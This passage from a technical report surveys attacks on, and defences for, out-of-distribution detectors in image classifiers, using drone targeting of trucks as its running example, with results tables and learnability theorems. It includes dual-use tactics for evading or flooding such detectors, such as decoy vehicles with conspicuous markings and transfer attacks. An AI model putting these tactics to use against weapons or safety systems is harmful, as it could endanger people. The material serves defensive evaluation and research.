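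Some of their higher scores may also overstate how well the detectors work. In one case, the neighbour-growth detector's AUROC rose from 0.74 against the original attack to 0.90 against the adaptive one. An attacker who knows about the detector can still use the original attack, so the detector's AUROC against such an attacker is at most 0.74. The rise suggests that the adaptive search worked badly. It used a single fixed weight for the detector's score, and Gursoy and Mansard's table shows how much that choice can matter.

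The best result for the defender comes from examining many inputs together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of new images differs from a reference set. One measure compares how widely the features are spread, and another compares how they respond to random noise. The experiments described here used CIFAR-10 photographs, changes of up to 4/255 and a false alarm rate of 5% per batch.

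With ten attacked images in a batch, the spread measure flagged 100% of batches before the attacker adapted to it and 19% afterwards. The combined test's detection rate fell only from 100% to 82%, and with 20 attacked images it was still 99.8%. An attacker can make each image slightly less unusual, but the remaining small differences become detectable when enough images share them.

Those batches contained only attacked images. When 80% of the images in each batch of 50 were ordinary, the combined test flagged only 35% of batches, even when the attack was not adapted to evade detection. The spread measure flagged 78%, but the adaptive attack had weakened that measure most. A drone that passes one disguised truck among many ordinary vehicles would therefore gain little from these tests. Fifty nearly identical frames of the truck would not count as fifty separate images either. Zhou and colleagues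 also note that a harmless change in the images can trigger the test, so a move to a new landscape could cause a false alarm.

### Making ordinary inputs look unfamiliar

An attacker can also do the reverse and raise the unfamiliarity score of ordinary inputs, to cause so many false alarms that the defender raises the threshold or switches the detector off. This is often easier because the attacker doesn't also have to control the classifier's label.

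Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested attacks on ordinary images, on unfamiliar images, and on both. Small changes to the images shifted the detection scores drastically in either direction. Such shifts can make a detector worse than guessing. Suppose that, without an attack, ordinary scores follow a normal distribution centred on 0, unfamiliar scores follow one centred on 2, and both have a variance of 1. A threshold of 1.64 then flags 5% of ordinary inputs and 64% of unfamiliar ones, and the AUROC is 0.92.

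If an attack lowers the score of every unfamiliar input by 1.5, the detector flags only 13% of them. If another attack raises the score of every ordinary input by 1.5, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 44%. With both attacks, ordinary inputs usually score as more unfamiliar than the unfamiliar ones, and the AUROC drops to 0.24. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because a higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets through even more unfamiliar inputs.

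In the field, this attack may not need a computer. An army can put stripes, tarpaulins or branches on vehicles of little value, and an OOD detector that works as intended should flag many of them. Flagged vehicles attract attention, so the tactic suits decoys or vehicles the army is willing to lose. Almost any conspicuous change can work, unlike in an attack that tries to stay below the detector's threshold.

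### What a credible test includes

A test should count an attack as successful only when the system gives the output the attacker wants and the detector, set to a stated false alarm rate, accepts the input. Gursoy and Mansard report this measure directly. AUROC alone can hide how the detector performs at the threshold an operator would use. The share of attacked images flagged can also mislead if many of those images never fooled the classifier.

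The detection threshold has to come from held-out images. One of Borji's Mahalanobis detectors, which used a separate covariance matrix for each class, at first appeared to withstand the adaptive attack because it flagged all of the altered images. But its threshold came from the images used to fit it, and its real false alarm rate was 77%. With a threshold from held-out images, it flagged none of the altered images.

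The tester also has to try hard to break the detector. If Gursoy and Mansard had tried only weights of 2 and 4, they would have found success rates of 15% to 31% and might have called TriScore robust. The effort of trying several weights, objectives and starting points is small compared with the harm of fielding a detector that fails. The tester should then report the best attack found for each system, including attacks that ignore the detector.

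Lorenz and colleagues propose a series of levels for such tests. A developer first tries strong attacks on the classifier, then uses larger models and realistic images, then works out how the detector could counter an attack, and finally tests the detector against adaptive attacks. They advise against relying on FGSM, because its single step makes it weak. They also suggest that not every OOD detector has to reach the last level. That is reasonable for a detector meant to notice a faulty camera, but less so for one protecting a targeting system, which an opponent has a reason to study.

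A test needs to state just as carefully what the attacker knows and can do. Carlini and Wagner's three attackers are a useful minimum, though for a targeting system it also matters whether the attacker has the classifier, the detector or both. A complete test would also try to make ordinary inputs look unfamiliar, then repeat the strongest attacks with objects in front of a real sensor.

### How far secrecy and physical limits help

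All the attacks in this section altered digital images, but a truck's owner cannot alter the images a targeting system captures. In RAND's field test, patches that almost eliminated detection when inserted digitally stopped working above about 100 feet. An adaptive attacker's task is harder than RAND's, because the same pattern must both fool the classifier and keep the detector's score low from every angle and in every light. A pixel change of 4/255 would probably be lost among camera noise, haze and mud.

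Physical attackers are not confined to changes within the 4/255 limit, however. Masked PGD and Borji's attack both allow large, visible changes, and a vehicle can carry a conspicuous pattern if nobody looks at the image. Neither result establishes that a printed pattern could evade an OOD detector outdoors.

Secrecy about the classifier offers some protection. The attacks on TriScore and on Borji's detectors used the network's exact gradients. An enemy without them would probably have to develop the attack on another network and rely on it transferring, because they are unlikely to see the targeting system's scores. Borji found a transfer rate of only 10% on ImageNet photographs, but those images are unusually specific to one network. Ordinary adversarial examples often transfer better, and in RAND's small test an attack developed on a substitute network was nearly as damaging as one developed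 with full knowledge of the network under attack. The attack would also be easier if the developers had built the system on a public model, or if the enemy recovered an intact drone carrying the software.

Keeping the detector secret seems to protect a system much less than keeping the network secret. In experiments by Borji and by Gursoy and Mansard, images optimised against one detector also passed others on the same network. An attacker may therefore be able to get past a new, secret scoring formula if the developer attaches it to a well-known public classifier.

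None of these limits protects against a convincing replica truck, whose builder needs no gradient and no access to the classifier.

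## Training and certifying detectors against attack

Developers can prepare an OOD detector for an adaptive attacker by running the attacker's search themselves during training. Some also prove that no small change to a particular image can make a network confident about it. Both approaches help against small changes to pixel values, but much less against changes like new paint on a truck.

### Adversarial training step by step

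Outlier exposure trains a network on sample outliers as they are. Adversarial training first alters each training image to cause the largest possible error. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, combine the two in four steps:

1. Collect ordinary images with their class labels, and give the outliers a label of their own, "unfamiliar".
2. Search for the small change to each image that most increases the network's error. This pushes a truck towards "unfamiliar" or a wrong class, and an outlier towards a known class. The search takes ten steps, and no pixel value may change by more than ε.
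3. Adjust the network so that it gives the altered images their correct labels.
4. Repeat with new searches, because each adjustment changes where the network is weakest.

In symbols, training reduces the average, over all training images x with labels y, of

max loss(x′, y), taken over every x′ within ε of x

The finished network's output for the extra class serves as the unfamiliarity score.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested their detector, RODEO, with a 1,000-step attack that raised the scores of ordinary images and lowered those of unfamiliar ones. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or 2/255 for the head scans. The table shows AUROC for the same design with and without adversarial training.

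| Test | Standard training, no attack | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One CIFAR-10 class against the other nine | 0.931 | 0.000 | 0.874 | 0.702 |
| Normal against abnormal head scans | 0.961 | 0.000 | 0.873 | 0.686 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.830 | 0.000 | 0.756 | 0.378 |

The attack completely reversed the ranking when the detector had no adversarial training. An adversarially trained detector kept much of its ability in the first two tests but did worse than guessing in the third, where the unfamiliar photographs closely resemble the ordinary ones. RODEO's average over nine unfamiliar collections was 0.695, but that includes easy ones such as handwritten digits. Adversarial training also lowered AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 when nobody was attacking.

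A variant that needs less computation alters only the outliers, using a single step to make them look more familiar. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier chose this method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* because altering ordinary images as well significantly worsened performance. Their classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 94.6% to 94.4%. But they tested resistance to attack with a single-step method, which Lorenz and colleagues advise against relying on. The detector also isn't trained against attacks that make ordinary inputs look unfamiliar.

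Detectors can also be trained to resist attack without a large set of outliers. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) attack only ordinary images during training and group each class tightly in the network's feature space. On CIFAR-10, their detector's AUROC, averaged over five attacks and a test without one, was about 7 points higher than that of Azizmalayeri and colleagues' robust detector.

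### Why the choice of outliers matters

An example in which each input is a single number shows how outliers can distort training. Suppose ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet follow one with a mean of 3, and both have a variance of 1. An attacker can shift any input by 0.5.

If the training outliers are also centred on 3, the detector learns a threshold of 1.5. Under attack, it flags 16% of ordinary inputs and misses 16% of unfamiliar ones. If the training outliers are centred on 6, the threshold moves to 3, and the detector misses 69% of the unfamiliar inputs. Mirzaei and colleagues prove more generally that the error under attack grows as the training outliers move farther from the ordinary data.

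The outliers also have to be varied. If they all lie above the ordinary values, a detector with one threshold will accept any input far below the ordinary values. With outliers on every side, the detector can learn a boundary that surrounds the ordinary data.

RODEO therefore makes its own outliers from the ordinary images. It first finds words close in meaning to a class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to an ordinary image and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise while steering the image towards one of those descriptions. Finally, it discards images that still match the original class too closely.

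The next table gives AUROC under attack when Mirzaei and colleagues changed only the source of the training outliers.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Head scans | Chest scans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random noise | 0.152 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.693 | 0.428 | 0.013 | 0.234 |
| RODEO's altered images | 0.702 | 0.946 | 0.686 | 0.583 |

ImageNet photographs worked almost as well as RODEO's images on CIFAR-10, which also consists of photographs, but they were nearly useless for head scans. Radar developers could face the same problem if they used internet photographs as outliers. Altering real radar images, as RODEO alters real scans, would keep the outliers closer to the ordinary data. However, the model that guides the alterations was trained on captioned pictures, so it may work less well on radar images.

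### Creating outliers in feature space

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2025) describes AROS, a method that generates artificial outliers as features rather than images. AROS first trains a classifier adversarially on ordinary images and computes the classifier's features for each one. It then fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and draws random points from the improbable outer parts of these distributions to serve as outliers. A second stage learns to separate these points from real features.

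The second stage treats a feature vector z as the starting point of a motion described by

dz/dt = h(z)

where h is a small network. Training encourages ordinary features and outliers to settle at separate resting points, and encourages the motion to cancel small disturbances. In the simplest case, dz/dt = −(z − z*), a disturbance from the resting point z* shrinks by a factor of e^(−t). After 5 units of time, the duration AROS uses, less than 1% of it remains.

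The table compares AUROC for AROS and RODEO under the same 1,000-step attack on both ordinary and unfamiliar images.

| Ordinary and unfamiliar images | Limit | RODEO, no attack | RODEO, attacked | AROS, no attack | AROS, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.756 | 0.378 | 0.882 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.615 | 0.290 | 0.743 | 0.670 |
| ImageNet, textures | 4/255 | 0.713 | 0.194 | 0.783 | 0.692 |
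| ImageNet, nature photographs | 4/255 | 0.727 | 0.150 | 0.846 | 0.753 |

The strongest of three attacks reduced AROS's score in the first row further, to 0.764. When Mirzaei and Mathis set the detector's threshold to hold one type of error to 5% on this pair, the other was 39% even without an attack and 45% with one.

Most of the resistance to attack came from the stability terms in training. Removing them lowered the score under attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from 0.801 to 0.176, while replacing the carefully placed outliers with random points in feature space lowered it only to 0.765.

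Mirzaei and Mathis base the stability terms on theorems about small disturbances near a resting point. These theorems do not guarantee that an altered image will start close enough to the right resting point. A layer that damps disturbances can also weaken the gradient that guides an attacker's search, so an independent test should also attack the features before they reach that layer.

### Guarantees within a small region

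A certificate is a proof that covers every possible change within a stated limit, including changes that an attack test might miss.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, obtain certificates by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose two pixel values are 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker can change each by 0.1. The first then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. If a unit in the network computes twice the first value minus three times the second, its result must lie between

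2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1

and

2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9

After a ReLU, the range becomes 0 to 0.9. Repeating this through every layer gives a limit on how far the raw score of any class can rise above the others. If that lead is at most m and there are K classes, the confidence cannot exceed

1 / (1 + (K − 1) × e^(−m))

With ten classes and a maximum lead of 1, the limit is about 23%. Equal probabilities would give 10%.

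The calculated ranges are usually too wide, because they allow combinations of values that no single image could produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore use a method called GOOD, which trains the network to keep the calculated limit on its confidence low for sample outliers. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 receives a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its classes. GOOD guarantees that the confidence stays below 22.7% if an attacker changes each pixel value by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network trained with ordinary outlier exposure also had low confidence in the original photograph, but a search among equally small changes found a version that made it overconfident.

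Requiring a low limit for every outlier can also make the network less confident on ordinary images if some outliers closely resemble the known classes. The version of GOOD in this example applies the full requirement only to the easiest 80% of outliers in each training batch.

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines such limits with a second guarantee, that confidence falls as inputs move far from the training data. This corrects the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues had proved occurs in ReLU networks, and it barely reduces accuracy.

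These results from 2020 and 2021 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what a certificate covers. The calculation starts from a particular image, such as one of a chimpanzee. It can prove that small changes to that image will not make the network confident about it, but not that the network will have low confidence in the next unfamiliar animal. It also does not stop an attacker from making ordinary images look unfamiliar.

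### The median of many noisy copies

Median smoothing can protect an existing detector without retraining. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, scores them all and takes the middle score. If five copies score 1, 2, 2, 3 and 30, the mean is 7.6 but the median is 2. An attacker therefore has to shift about half of the scores to move the median far.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, also use the spread of these scores. Their detector, ROSS, relies on the observation that noise tends to change the scores of unfamiliar images more. It uses familiarity scores, so a high value means that an image looks ordinary. If m is the median and v is the typical distance of the scores from it, the final score is

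min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) × (1 + 0.05 / v)

Here t is a threshold that 95% of held-out ordinary images exceed. Suppose t is 5 and two images both have a median of 6. The final score is 7 for an image with a v of 0.05 and 6.1 for one with a v of 0.5. Images with medians below t get no bonus, because some very unfamiliar images have low but stable scores.

More noise makes ROSS harder to attack but less accurate on unaltered images. The table gives its average AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data. The attack makes unfamiliar images look ordinary.

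| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

Stoica and colleagues chose noise of 0.1. GEN, the score that ROSS smooths in this test, reached only 0.241 and 0.035 against the same two attacks, so ROSS is a large improvement. But at a 5% false alarm rate, ROSS missed 46% of unfamiliar images without an attack, 70% under attack at 4/255 and 88% at 8/255. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, its AUROC at 4/255 was 0.577, only slightly better than guessing.

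ROSS normally scores 25 copies of each image. The supplement to *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* reports that this takes 11.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for a single score. The difference is small because a graphics processor can handle the copies together, but the computation is still about 25 times as large and could cause a much longer delay on a small drone's processor. Using five copies instead of 25 changed AUROC by less than one percentage point in each of six attack tests, and raised it slightly in four of them.

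The main attacks targeted the original score, not ROSS. The supplement also describes an adaptive attack that averages its gradients over random noise. With a perturbation limit of 4/255 and five noisy copies, it left AUROC about 3 points higher than the standard attack did, so the standard attack remains the better measure of ROSS's safety. Black-box attacks of up to 8/255 could not reliably defeat ROSS.

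Median smoothing can also support a certificate, but not a useful one at these settings. If the noise has standard deviation σ and an attack moves the image by a straight-line distance r, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy scores:

Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution below a. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 4/255 gives an r of about 0.87. With σ at 0.1, r/σ is 8.7, which puts the two percentiles too close to 0% and 100% to measure with any practical number of copies. The evidence for ROSS is therefore experimental.

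### A second network that checks the first

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) describes a detector for adversarial examples, not for new classes of object. The method leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it as a verifier. During training, a search looks for small changes to images that make the classifier choose a wrong class and the verifier fail to recognize the correct one. The search also tries to match the wrong class's "activation signature", a pattern of internal activity typical of genuine images of that class. The verifier then learns to give these altered images their original labels.

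In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set the thresholds to reject about 5% of ordinary images, then attacked both networks together. They measured the bypass rate, which is the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the verifier.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, an average of 57% of successful attacks got past the verifier, compared with more than 99% for detectors based on energy or maximum softmax probability. In a separate comparison, removing the adaptive attacks from the verifier's training raised the share that got past it from 53.8% to 99.8%.

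The signatures did not improve detection. A verifier trained without them had a lower bypass rate (51%) but was less accurate on ordinary images.

The verifier did much worse against a type of attack absent from its training. This attack limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images instead of the change to each pixel value. The bypass rate was about 95% on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers, but 38% on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs. The size of the allowed change may explain part of this difference. The distance limit was 3.0. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 5.2 for a full-size STL-10 image, so on STL-10 the new attack was more restricted than the one used in training.

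### New paint is a large change

All of these methods prepare for small numerical changes to an image. Painting a dark green surface white might raise a pixel value from 60 to 220 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. That change of 160 is 20 times the 8/255 limit. Even a passing cloud can exceed the limit by dimming a pixel from 200 to 180.

Developers cannot solve this by greatly increasing ε. If an attacker could change every value by half the full scale, they could turn any image into the same plain grey. No detector could then tell attacked images of ordinary trucks from attacked images of unfamiliar ones. A useful ε must be small enough to keep the two kinds of image distinguishable.

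A detector therefore has to recognise an image of a newly painted truck, or of an unknown type of vehicle, as unfamiliar before protection against small changes to the image is of any use. Training for that protection may make unfamiliar images harder to recognise, as it did for RODEO.

If the detector has flagged the truck with a score far enough past the threshold, an enemy still cannot remove the flag by adding a faint pattern to the paint or slightly altering the image data on its way to the classifier. They need a larger change, which is harder to hide from a person looking at the image. The flag should also be less likely to disappear when camera noise varies between frames.

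AROS provides some evidence of this wider benefit. When Mirzaei and Mathis applied 15 kinds of ordinary image damage, including noise, blur, fog and snow, AROS separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an average AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.710 for RODEO. Adversarial training alone evidently does not ensure this benefit, since RODEO also uses it.

Developers could apply the same training procedure to larger physical changes by searching over simulated stripes, tarpaulins and lighting instead of individual pixel values. This would prepare a detector for the variations the simulation can produce. KataGo repeatedly lost to slightly different rings, which is a reason to also test the detector on designs from outside the simulation.

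## What can be proved about detecting unfamiliar inputs

The certificates described above each cover one network and small changes to one image. Other theorems apply to every possible detector, so they can show that some goals are impossible. Theorems showing that detection can work rest on assumptions that an adversary may be able to break.

### Learning from ordinary data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no training procedure can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from ordinary examples, however many it receives, when some inputs can come from either the ordinary or the unfamiliar source. They also proved this for many models when the two sources do not overlap but nothing else is known about the unfamiliar inputs.

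To state this formally, let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs that a system meets in use. A rule's total error is

(1 − α) × (error rate on ordinary inputs) + α × (share of unfamiliar inputs accepted)

Detection is learnable if some training procedure, given more and more ordinary examples, produces rules whose total error approaches the lowest of any available rule. The error must approach that minimum at a guaranteed rate for every α and every pair of sources under consideration.

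When ordinary and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the best detector can depend on α, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Suppose ordinary vehicles look like A or B, equally often, and unfamiliar ones look like B or C, equally often. A detector should accept A and flag C. If 10% of vehicles are unfamiliar, accepting B gives a total error of 5% and flagging it gives 45%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the two figures swap. The ordinary examples are the same in both cases, so training on more of them cannot determine whether to flag B.

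Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar results for AUROC, which does not depend on α. A detector that ranks A as more unfamiliar than B has an AUROC of 0.75 if an adversary displays only A, and 0.25 if the adversary displays only B. Ranking B higher reverses the figures. *GradPCA* (2025) includes a more general theorem that, for any detector, some source of unfamiliar inputs makes it no better than guessing. A supply of perfect replica trucks is one such source.

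Fang and colleagues conjectured that detection is learnable if a simple class of rules contains a perfect one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproved this with a very simple class, in which each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. Suppose ordinary values are spread evenly over that range but never equal one particular number, and every unfamiliar value equals that number. The rule that rejects only that number is perfect, but any finite set of examples leaves out almost every number, so a learner cannot tell from the examples which one to reject. A detector that flags 5% of the range will catch the unfamiliar value only if it is in that 5%.

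Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that no learner can guarantee a total error below α(1 − α) for all pairs of sources that do not overlap. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

### When a gap separates the two kinds

Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every ordinary one. The detector accepts an input x if

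‖x − x_i‖ ≤ τ for at least one training example x_i

This is a nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold of τ. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none lies within τ of an ordinary one. Its only errors are false alarms about ordinary inputs that lie more than τ from every training example, and these become rarer with more examples. If the ordinary data lie within a region of known size, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples will make false alarms acceptably rare.

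The number of examples needed can be enormous. Suppose N cells, each at most τ across, cover the ordinary data. After n independent examples, the expected false alarm rate is at most N / (2.718 × n), so guaranteeing an expected rate of at most 5% takes about 7.4 examples per cell. With two features and ten divisions along each, N is 100 and about 740 examples are enough. With ten features divided the same way, N is 10 billion and the guarantee takes about 74 billion examples. Real data usually occupy far fewer cells, which is one reason detectors can work with many fewer examples.

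A gap between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs is plausible when the unfamiliar images come from a different type of sensor. It is doubtful when they show an unknown truck, which may resemble a known truck more closely than two views of the known truck resemble each other. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a limit on how sharply the density of unfamiliar inputs can change may replace the gap. This limit prevents unfamiliar inputs from concentrating right beside ordinary ones. But an army that builds hundreds of copies of one good decoy would produce such a concentration.

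In theory, digital images avoid the limits set by the theorems, because there are only finitely many possible images. For the standard networks that Fang and colleagues studied, this is enough to make detection learnable when the sources do not overlap. However, there are 256^150,528 possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, so a guarantee that depends on this number is useless in practice.

### From a detector to a classifier

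Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector that withstands malicious changes of a given size can build a classifier that withstands changes half as large, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. This limits how much easier it can be to detect small malicious changes to an image than to classify the changed image correctly, even though a detector only has to flag the change.

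The theorem applies to a system that either labels or rejects each image. The system is robust on an ordinary image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. If the system is not robust on a share β of ordinary images, the new classifier errs on at most a share β when the changes are no larger than ε/2.

Suppose ε is 8/255 and an attacker has changed a truck's image x by at most 4/255, producing x̂. The classifier works in two steps:

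1. Run the original system on x̂. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within 4/255 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search must succeed, because x itself is within 4/255 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find another image x′ first, but x′ is at most 4/255 from x̂, and x̂ is at most 4/255 from x, so x′ is at most 8/255 from x. Within that distance, the system either rejects an image or labels it correctly. Since it accepted x′, its label for x′ is correct.

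The second step takes the most computation. For a CIFAR-10 image, changing each value by up to 4/255 allows nine levels for most of the 3,072 values, which gives up to about 10^2,931 candidate images. A gradient search would examine far fewer but could miss the images that the system accepts.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 can be turned into a detector that withstands changes of ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2, including some unaltered images. With unlimited computing, the option to reject therefore roughly doubles the size of change that a system can withstand.

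This gives researchers a way to check whether a claim about detection is plausible. Tramèr converted the claims for 14 published detectors into claims about classifiers, and 12 of the 14 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. For example, Miller and colleagues reported in 2019 that their CIFAR-10 detector was robust on 75% of images to changes of up to 2.9 in straight-line distance. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which explains much of the excess in claimed robustness.

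The comparison does not prove those claims false, because a very slow classifier might be more robust than the fast ones researchers normally build. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, since the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Results from certified methods fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier was correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, and a separate certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

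The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it changes, does not obey this rule, so the theorem does not cover patches. The theorem also does not cover a new type of vehicle, because it is not an altered version of anything in the training data.

### Guarantees for a learner that may abstain

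*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a system choosing between two labels, such as "target" and "not a target", can limit its errors even on inputs chosen by an all-knowing adversary, without rejecting many ordinary ones. The proof assumes that the system may abstain and can examine the unlabelled test inputs before answering.

The learner needs the test inputs because an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it indefinitely. Each copy may look ordinary, but a dense cluster of them is suspicious. The algorithm, called Rejectron, looks for such clusters as follows:

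1. Train a rule h that labels every training example correctly.
2. Search the same class of rules for a rival that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, then search for another rival. Stop when there is none.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there can be at most 1/ε rounds. The correct rule agrees with h on all the training examples, so if the accepted inputs that h gets wrong still made up more than a share ε of all test inputs, the correct rule would be a rival and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so it should rarely reject a new input from the same source.

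The formal bound depends on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with nine features has a d of 10. Given n training examples and n test inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the test inputs and the rejection rate on ordinary ones are both at most

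√((2d / n) × log₂(2n)) + (1 / n) × log₂(1 / δ)

The table gives this bound when d is 10 and δ is 1%.

| Training examples, and test inputs | Bound on each rate |
|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 17.0% |
| 100,000 | 5.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0% |

A developer can trade the error rate against the rejection rate. With 100,000 of each, allowing an error rate of up to 10% lowers the bound on rejections to 3.5%, while allowing at most 1% raises it to 35%.

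The error rate is measured over the whole batch, so a bound on it may give little protection against an enemy who alters only a few inputs. A bound of 5.9% allows 5,900 errors among 100,000 inputs. If the enemy has altered only 1,000 of those inputs, the system could misclassify all 1,000 and still satisfy the guarantee.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. Half of the adversarial test set came from eight letters that the classifier had misread, each repeated 3,000 times with one pixel slightly changed. A second classifier learned to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, and the system rejected inputs that clearly belonged to the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an established method that decides what to reject without seeing the test inputs, failed on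 the repeated letters but did very well on capital letters, which were also missing from training.

Rejectron works only if a computer can find the best rule in the class, which can be very hard even for simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms whose computing time grows manageably with the number of features, for classes such as linear classifiers. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives another such algorithm, which fits a classifier by polynomial regression and then compares training and test inputs to decide where to use it.

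Other learners accept or reject the test data as a whole. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a learner that either returns a classifier with a guaranteed error rate or rejects the entire test set, which it may do only if it has detected a distribution shift. This would help decide whether to trust a classifier in a new region, but it cannot identify a single suspicious truck.

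### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A drone often has to respond to an input before it has collected a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that receives one input per round and either predicts its label or abstains. An adversary may insert any input in any round. Each wrong prediction counts as an error, and so does each abstention on an ordinary input, but abstaining on an inserted input does not.

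If a learner cannot abstain, an adversary can cause unlimited errors even on a very simple problem. Suppose the correct rule is a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1. The adversary can keep presenting the midpoint of the range where the cut-off might still lie. A learner that can abstain can decline to answer in that range, and few ordinary inputs fall there once the range is narrow.

If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, its total penalty over T rounds grows no faster than d² × log T, however many inputs the adversary inserts. Increasing T from 1,000 to a million only doubles this limit.

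The problem is much harder when the learner doesn't know the distribution. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) proved that for some class with a VC dimension of only 1, and any a between 0 and 1, an adversary can force every learner to make an expected T^a / 32 errors or T^(1 − a) / 2 needless abstentions, at least, over T rounds. With a at 1/2, a million rounds would bring at least 31 expected errors or 500 expected needless abstentions. Their algorithm keeps both numbers growing more slowly than T for every class with a finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance. Against an adversary who reacts to the learner, they proved this only for certain classes, including linear classifiers, and the general case remains open.

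*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to systems that choose a sequence of actions. When the environment no longer behaves as it did in training, the system hands control to an expert.

### Would a targeting system meet the assumptions?

Rejectron needs a batch of test data. An intelligence centre reviewing a day of recorded images has one, but a drone approaching a single truck does not, even if it has hundreds of frames of that truck. Rejectron's error bound holds for any test inputs, but its bound on rejections assumes that the unaltered inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. A new landscape or season breaks that assumption, and the system may then abstain often even without enemy action.

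The requirement for a simple class of rules is harder to meet. If d were a million, roughly realistic for a small neural network, a 5% bound would require about 29 billion training examples and as many test inputs. A developer could reduce d by keeping a trained network fixed and learning a linear rule from a few of its features, but the theorem requires some rule in the class to label every input correctly, including the enemy's. No rule based on those features can do this if the network gives a target and a harmless vehicle the same features, as Li and colleagues' network nearly did with cats and dogs.

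All these guarantees for abstention also depend on correct labels. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best rule in the class mislabels 1% of both the training and the test data, no learner can guarantee that both rates stay below 3.5%. A perfect replica truck violates the assumption, because the same sensor readings then have two correct labels. The sequential learners need a correct label after every round, or at least after every prediction, but in war an army may never find out whether a distant truck was real.

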